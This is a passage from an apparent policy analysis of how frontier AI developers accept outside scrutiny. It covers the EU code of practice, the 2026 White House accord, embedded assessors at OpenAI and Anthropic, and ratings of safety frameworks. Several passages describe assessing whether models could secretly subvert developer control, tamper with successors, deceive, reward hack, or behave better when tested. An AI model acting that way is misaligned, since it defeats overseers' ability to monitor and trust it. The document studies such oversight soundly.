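This exception suits a small update to a model that has already been fully assessed. It is less useful to a developer that only trails its rivals, because it requires detailed knowledge of the reference model. Under the code, a company is assumed to know enough about its own models, but about another developer's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Cohere, for example, would struggle to use one of Anthropic's closed models as its reference. G42's framework, by contrast, lets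 G42 rely on evaluations of another developer's stronger model.

But the exception also lets a model that was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025 serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. The exception wouldn't cover a much more capable successor, but it might let xAI release a smaller model without outside evaluation.

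The second exception applies if a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These conditions are much stricter than OpenAI's condition that outside testing be "available and feasible", which doesn't commit OpenAI to look for an evaluator.

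After release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly safe exception applies. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They also may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms give evaluators far more freedom than testers have under the contract excerpt OpenAI has published.

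### What goes to the AI Office and what the public sees

Signatories send most of their evidence to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text by the time of release | A summary, under the same condition |
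| Test results | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation | A high-level description |
| Outside evaluation | Available reports and the access evaluators had, or the reasons for using none | No specific requirement |
| Similarly safe models | A justification of that status | No report required |

The company may redact the AI Office's copy of a Model Report only where national security law requires it. A public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies an interim version without delay and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The random samples let a regulator see how a model answered and how the company scored those answers, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on an average score.

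The EU code requires less public disclosure than California law. In California, a large developer must publish at least a summary of its risk assessment for each new frontier model. Under the code, a developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and the developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary.

Under the code, signatories assess their own adherence to their frameworks at least once a year, record any breaches, and plan how to fix problems that could recur. They get external assurance only "as appropriate", so the code doesn't firmly require an outside compliance review. But they must keep records of their main decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the office could carry out much of such a review itself.

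### Who signed, and what has happened since August 2026

As of September 2026, the signatories named in European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included seven of the nine companies compared here.

| Developer | Code of practice |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three chapters |
| OpenAI | All three chapters |
| Google | All three chapters |
| Microsoft | All three chapters |
| Amazon | All three chapters |
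| Cohere | All three chapters |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| Nvidia | Not on the list |

xAI did not sign the EU code's chapters on transparency and copyright, but the chapter it did sign covers outside evaluation of severe risks. Neither Google nor xAI firmly promises outside testing in its own framework, but both accepted the code's rule on it when they signed, which brought the companies' commitments closer together.

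Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, arguing that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Companies that don't sign give up some legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. If Meta had signed, it would have had to seek outside evaluators before selling Muse Spark 1.1 in the EU, unless the model qualified as similarly safe.

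Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order companies to reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, 3% would be €3 billion, which makes the EU fine a much more serious threat than California's $1 million per violation.

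The AI Office may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Reading long reports from several developers would occupy much of a small team before it tested any models.

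The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Enforcement may depend heavily on insiders, as in California.

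### Federal plans to require audits or override the states

Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, so Congress could weaken or replace the state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a successful legal challenge could stop the state from enforcing it.

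Some members of Congress have offered outside audits in exchange for limits on state laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

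Neither California nor New York appears to require an audit, so this trade could improve outside scrutiny if the auditors had deep access and could publish their findings. It would weaken scrutiny if the states lost their disclosure rules and the public never saw the audits.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By then, eleven AI bills had passed House committees, including one that would require outside audits of advanced developers, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Federally required audits were therefore still only a proposal when the White House accord introduced a voluntary version that month.

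### A developer that promises nothing

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 calculations. It has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, has no testing agreement with any government, and never uses outside testers. It plans to sell the model in California, New York and the EU in early 2027.

| Jurisdiction | What the public learns | What the authorities learn | Must outsiders test the model? |
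|---|---|---|---|
| California | The framework, summaries of risk assessments and their results, and the fact that no outsider took part | Summaries of assessments of internal use, and serious incidents | No |
| New York | The framework and other risk documents, probably much as in California | Filed disclosures and incidents | Apparently not |
| EU | A summary of the training content | That the model exists, serious incidents, and documents the AI Office requests | Only if the AI Office uses its power to evaluate the model |

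If a company's own tests show that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, California requires it to publish a summary of the result, though it may redact dangerous details. In the EU, the company must notify the European Commission of the model, evaluate it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, according to an explanation by the Commission. If the company hasn't signed the EU's code of practice, it must show in some other way that it has done enough. The AI Office could object to a lack of outside evaluation, but a company that hasn't signed the code hasn't accepted its specific rule on this.

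If the same company earned only $300 million, its duties in the EU would be broadly similar, because the EU's threshold depends on the model. In California, it would no longer have to publish a framework or any risk assessment. Its transparency report would need only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. The company would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

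California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether to update the definitions that determine which developers and models the law covers. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

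## The White House accord of September 2026 and assessors inside the labs

Congress had passed no law requiring outside audits of AI developers by September 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on audits at the White House. In December, the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to some of its internal models, records or staff. These assessors see much more than either company's safety framework promises outsiders, but those at OpenAI have less access than its chief executive had promised.

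### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face that summer, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while only the company's staff are using a model. It might, for instance, tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, including on whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

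Apollo concludes that outsiders need the same access as employees. It has an interest in that conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its point about company procedures is hard to dispute, since no amount of querying a finished model will reveal whether anyone at the company reads the alerts.

Anthropic pledged this kind of access before OpenAI did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 12 September, Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026).

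In its ordinary sense, "employee-like access" is a generous promise. An employee can usually read colleagues' messages, ask whoever is likely to know the answer to a question, and follow up a surprising document without first explaining why. An assessor with the same freedom could find problems nobody had asked them to look for.

Ten days later, OpenAI described what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, set out four areas to assess and seven principles for assessing them. The first area is OpenAI's safety cases. Each consists of claims that evidence can test, and must state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk.

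OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence supports a safety case, whether training rewards models for deception or for getting around restrictions, and whether its staff followed the conditions in the safety case. The last question is close to a compliance review. If OpenAI had allowed a training run to continue only while a certain check was working, an assessor could look for days when it wasn't. But the assessor would be comparing OpenAI's conduct with the safety case, not the Preparedness Framework, and might miss a broken promise that appears only in the framework.

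OpenAI proposes "grey box" access for testing its safeguards against misuse, in which testers know only part of how a system works. It expects to divide the safety cases among several assessors according to their expertise. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but it risks leaving no outsider who sees the whole argument, as does Anthropic's right to split a Risk Report among reviewers.

### The accord and its deadlines

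The four-point White House accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", followed at the end of September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to third-party evaluation and to an independent board committee that would review progress reports on each company's controls.

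Koch describes the commitment on outsiders as a promise to partner with an independent external "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator typically tests models, while an auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard. A company that hired an evaluator to test its next model would have kept the promise as Koch describes it, even if no outsider checked whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

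The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was very hard for somebody to come in and get into such complex models, although the developers had just promised to let outsiders try. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was less hopeful, saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

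At first the accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. SpaceX took part as xAI's owner. The White House published the list on 3 December, and Stan (2026) reproduces it in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
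|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap of the technical safety controls it plans, with dates | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent board members that will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

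A fixed date is a firmer trigger than most of the companies' frameworks contain, because nobody has to decide first that a model is dangerous enough to need outside scrutiny. But the list only requires companies to hire auditors. As Stan points out, it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also sets no terms for what they may see, how independent they must be or whether they may publish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give its auditor one small task and still meet the deadline.

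A company could also choose an auditor whose work has little to do with dangerous models. xAI, for example, already cites SOC 2 evaluations of its information security, and the public would learn almost nothing new about Grok if xAI hired another firm for the same work. The companies have to announce their roadmaps for technical controls, but the list doesn't require them to name their auditors, so outsiders may not find out whom they chose.

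The dates are also in an awkward order. The auditors are due a month before the minimum internal standards, so at first they may have little to compare the companies' conduct with. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by 31 January, the same day the standards are due, and the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting.

### What OpenAI's first assessors may examine

OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presented the assessments as part of honoring the accord, and finds this plausible. If so, OpenAI had its outside assessors in place before the companies agreed on a deadline.

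Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table combines these with OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased, with training data, test results and monitoring systems |
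| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints and transcripts from that run, with records from monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | A handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only, with selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
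| Goodfire | Training runs and alignment, studied through the models' internal workings | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |

Apollo has the largest of the projects with a published size, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests can't provoke them to do so.
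- They haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Checking the claim about internal use probably requires the widest access. Even if OpenAI's monitors flagged a hundred suspicious actions and all of them were harmless, a model might have done something worse that they missed. An assessor would need to see a good deal of unflagged activity to have much confidence that it hadn't.

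By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had openly complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

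METR's first project covers only one of OpenAI's training runs, but within it METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. If METR finds a model lying about its work in one transcript, it can look for the same behaviour in thousands of others, which a tester with a fixed list of questions could not do. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

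Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. It can run some of its own tests on the available models and request more access during that time. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to limit its refusals.

OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle unreleased models. But it lets OpenAI turn away an assessor of its own models, though on narrower grounds than a general right of refusal. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI says its protocols for the four assessments also cover conflict disclosures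 and cooling-off periods.

Goodfire's project is the least like an audit. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and they will use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns during the project. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, but also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public is less likely to learn from it whether OpenAI's account of its own safety is accurate.

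### Whom the assessors may talk to

Much of what an assessor needs to know isn't in any document. Staff may remember that a test gave strange results before someone rewrote it, or know which warnings people tend to ignore. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and said that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

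Apollo's assessors may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't yet on the approved list.

If an engineer wanted to tell Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning about a model, these terms would let OpenAI learn about the conversation before it had properly begun. Many people in that position would prefer to say nothing. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer might reveal secrets unrelated to safety. But Apollo's staff already work with confidential material, and OpenAI can ask for redactions before they publish.

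Apollo can publish what it hears in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo has independent evidence. If an employee mentions that a safety check was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This procedure protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing fact out of the report if the only evidence is an employee's word. Readers would see that the company had declined to confirm something, but they probably wouldn't know what.

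OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers gives its staff another reason for caution. According to Koch, it came two days after the company signed the accord. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations.

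These statements don't show who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't disclose without revealing more confidential information. Either way, an employee deciding how frankly to answer an assessor's questions will remember that OpenAI fired a colleague whose job included talking to evaluators.

### What the assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on the remaining claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. That restriction is a clear improvement on the contract excerpt OpenAI published in 2025, which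 set no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing publication.

Transluce accepted a more serious restriction on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. It will examine at least one of them but is not allowed to publish any results about it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but missed obvious deception by an internal one, its public report could include only the first finding. This is strange, because dangers inside the company are one of the main reasons to embed assessors there.

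The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. The committee could press OpenAI's executives to fix a problem that the public never hears about. Transluce would raise any disagreement about access or redactions first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, and it can go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. The process has no step for appealing to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

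Both groups have the right to tell readers about the limits on their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. Its reports will include the questions it could not assess, and Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These disclosures help readers judge how far to trust a conclusion, but they can't make up for the missing evidence. A reader who learns that redactions affected a finding still won't know whether the real situation is better or worse than the report suggests.

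Constantin notes that OpenAI's September principles would also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is normal practice for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. There is less reason to wait if an assessor finds that staff ignored a condition in a safety case, because publishing that doesn't usually help an attacker.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

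Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, noting that the partners are credible and that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of retreat from the stronger promise to the weaker one. Korbak made the same complaint after his dismissal, calling the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

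Ahmad defended the programme, saying that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for testing key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learned with the industry.

This is a fair defence of starting small. An assessor with full access could leak anything it reads, and a company that has never hosted outsiders in this way will need practice. OpenAI and Transluce already intend to carry out a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, though they haven't finalised the details. But the critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce, which negotiated its access and has an interest in good relations with OpenAI, states that the access is "not comparable" to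 an employee's. OpenAI could have said in November that employee-like access was still the goal and that the pilots were a first step towards it.

Judged by Apollo's own argument for embedded evaluators, the pilots do much better on timing than on breadth. Assessors can study models during training and internal use, long before release, which no test of a finished product allows. But they see only selected parts of how the company works, and most of Apollo's concerns about procedures call for an outsider who can examine what the company hasn't chosen to show.

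### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

When Altman made his promise, METR had already been working inside Anthropic for a month. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR took no payment.

To find out how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the team reviewed employee surveys, staffing data, computing power figures, and internal test results for both released and unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees.

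For its main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how it is calculated. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR ultimately estimated around twice the historical rate for well-specified tasks, and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

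An outsider could have made this comparison roughly from the scores of released models, but finding the cause required internal evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Access to internal evidence also let METR check Anthropic's reasoning in the August Risk Report.

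Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the material could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since a faster race would leave everyone less time for precautions. But as AI systems get better at speeding up research, the details become more useful to competitors and Anthropic's case for withholding them gets stronger, so the public could see the least evidence when the danger is greatest.

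The terms of METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the easiest to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Whether AI is accelerating the company's research | Whether models could subvert their developers' control |
| Staff | About 15 interviews | Approved employees, and others after involving OpenAI |
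| Unreleased models | Internal performance data, without unrestricted access to the models | Selected models and checkpoints |
| Redactions | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing limits | METR could report whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused attestations affected its conclusions |

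OpenAI's terms are at least as good as Anthropic's in several respects. Apollo has more people and more time than METR, can work with unreleased models, and has a written limit on the reasons for redactions. METR's big advantage was having a broad question about the company as a whole and enough evidence to answer it. Apollo's public complaints about scope suggest that it may not be able to answer a question that broad.

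Lorica also notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Most employees probably don't either, so this alone doesn't show that Anthropic broke its own pledge. A harder test will be whether Anthropic gives assessors the same access when they study subjects other than the pace of research, such as whether it followed its safety policy.

Neither company promises any of this in its safety framework, so either could decline to renew its assessors' agreements next year without violating that framework.

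### The other signatories and the companies that stayed out

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have the same deadline as Anthropic and OpenAI for hiring an auditor. Google could ask its auditor to examine its finding that AI wasn't greatly accelerating the company's research, since its report on Gemini 4 Argon has no section on outside testing of that finding.

Meta promises in its framework that when it releases a frontier model, it will report how much time and access evaluators had, which should help the public learn about any outside testing. That promise may not cover an auditor who checks procedures without testing a model. xAI deleted the section on third-party review from its framework in June, so when SpaceX agreed to the December deadline, it accepted a form of scrutiny that xAI's policy no longer mentioned.

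Anyone can test Nvidia's open-weight models, but only someone with internal access can find out what the company knew about them before release. The accord adds an auditor with that access, though Nvidia's safety framework contains few definite promises for the auditor to check.

Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere are not among the accord's six signatories, so the December deadlines do not apply to them. All three have, however, accepted the rule on outside evaluation in the EU code of practice.

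## What independent ratings find

Outside researchers have scored AI developers on both their promises and their conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI score well on both. Google DeepMind promises outsiders no more than a typical second-tier company does, and Amazon and Microsoft score higher than at least one leading developer on several kinds of promise. The leading developers also generally score higher on conduct, although Meta named more outside testers for its flagship model than any of them did.

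### Scores for written promises

In December 2025, METR counted how many of nine common elements appeared in each of twelve frameworks. The three leading developers have all nine, while the six main second-tier companies average just under seven. Of those six, Meta and Microsoft also have all nine, Amazon has eight and xAI has six, but Nvidia and Cohere bring the average down.

Only one of the nine elements, accountability, has much to do with outsiders, and internal oversight alone can satisfy it. Measuring how much the promises differ requires scoring their strength.

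In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm commitments than for discretionary wording. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

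The table gives the companies' scores on four measures of outside scrutiny, with a simple average for each group. "Repeat tests" means third parties replicate the developer's capability tests. "Transparency" combines reporting on risks, describing how the company governs them, and sharing information with governments and other developers.

| Developer | Repeat tests | External auditors | Sharing test results | Transparency |
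|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 90% | 72% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% | 75% | 53% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 50% | 28% |
| Leading average | 28% | 45% | 72% | 51% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 25% | 37% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 58% |
| Amazon | 25% | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 50% | 37% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| Second-tier average | 9% | 18% | 42% | 43% |

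The leading developers have the higher average in every column, but the group has only three companies, so one can change its average a lot. Google scores below the second-tier average for external auditors and transparency, and only slightly above it for the other two measures. Without Google, the leading developers' average for external auditors would be 63%. The main gap on these measures separates Anthropic and OpenAI from nearly all the other companies.

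Amazon and Microsoft are the exceptions. Both score higher than OpenAI on transparency. Microsoft and OpenAI score equally on sharing test results because both firmly promise to publish them. Amazon matches OpenAI on external auditors and repeat tests.

Some of Amazon's marks look generous. It scored 75% for sharing information with governments and other developers, while OpenAI scored 10%. Amazon's score is partly due to its promise to share information about threats, but it doesn't promise to share its models' test results.

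The scores for external auditors also cover different kinds of work. OpenAI got its 50% for outside checks on its security and stress tests of its safeguards, neither of which would show whether it had followed its framework. Of the twelve developers, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic and G42 firmly promised a compliance review. G42 scored 90%, the highest mark, for promising "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write that framework. This conflict of interest is a reason to treat G42's other scores with some care, but anyone can check the wording of this promise.

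Adding G42, Magic and South Korea's Naver to the second tier raises its average for external auditors from 18% to 24%, entirely because of G42. Including the three companies lowers the average for sharing test results from 42% to 31%, because Magic and Naver both scored zero on it.

Even in the best frameworks, companies promise outsiders little control. G42 and Magic scored highest, at 25%, on letting third parties vet their methods of testing capabilities, while all three leading developers got 10%. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

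Across all 65 criteria, the leading developers average 29% and the six main second-tier companies 16%. The scores are low partly because the criteria set a demanding standard taken from much older industries. But a framework that combined the highest-scoring promise on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could promise a good deal more by copying what others already promise.

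Stelling and colleagues suggest two explanations for the strong promises of some smaller developers. Leading companies may have something to learn from them, or a company without a leading model may find ambitious promises easier to publish because fewer people press it to carry them out. A score for G42's framework can't settle which explanation is right because it doesn't show whether an audit ever took place.

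### Scores that newer frameworks have overtaken

Five of the nine companies in the table have revised their frameworks since Stelling and colleagues scored them. SaferAI has also updated its company ratings, most recently in July 2026.

Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Its high score for sharing information relied partly on a promise, since dropped, to notify the US government. But outside reviewers may now publish criticism of its Risk Reports, so its zero for the independence of outside reports seems too harsh today, at least for reviews under the new rules. Anthropic still promises a yearly compliance review, the commitment that earned most of its 75% for external auditors.

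xAI's scores are for the framework of August 2025, which was already weaker than its draft of that February. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "may notify". It still scored 50% for having outsiders check its account of how a model might contribute to a disaster, twice OpenAI's mark. The June 2026 framework doesn't promise that the experts it consults will come from outside the company, so xAI would probably lose that advantage now.

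Meta has moved in the opposite direction. Its first framework got 25% for sharing test results, but Meta now firmly promises to publish a report when it releases a frontier model. If that promise earned the same 75% as OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and xAI's score fell to zero, the second-tier average would rise only from 42% to 46%. The two changes would largely cancel out, so the average would not show the large difference between two companies whose models are about equally strong.

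Google's current policy, version 3.1, still lacks commitments on publishing test results and on outside audits, so its low scores on those points should still hold. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review Google's decisions. Version 3.0 made this internal oversight harder to follow by replacing them with an "appropriate governance function". Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Stelling and colleagues scored, still appears to be in force, as does Amazon's 2025 text.

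### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Companies may do more or less than they promise, so ratings of their conduct need separate treatment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined sixteen companies that had accepted eight commitments in 2023 or 2024, including external red-teaming, sharing information with governments and reporting publicly on models.

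The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each, they looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon scored highest, each with at least 60%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The first three are leading developers. The other three are second-tier, and they scored above Cohere and Nvidia, which are in the same tier. xAI wasn't among the sixteen companies rated.

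Membership of the Frontier Model Forum doesn't necessarily make a company more open. All six members signed in the first round, in July 2023, so they had longer to act than companies that signed later. Apple signed a year later, only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Two of the 30 indicators also cover whether a company uses a forum to share information and whether that forum covers risks, so joining could by itself add almost seven percentage points to a company's score.

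The overall scores are a rough guide to outside scrutiny. Only eleven of the 30 indicators concern it directly: one on external red-teaming, one on sharing information with governments, two on rewards for outsiders who find faults, and seven on public reporting. Others cover subjects such as watermarking and protecting children. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that briefed officials privately would get no credit, even though it had never promised to publish such briefings.

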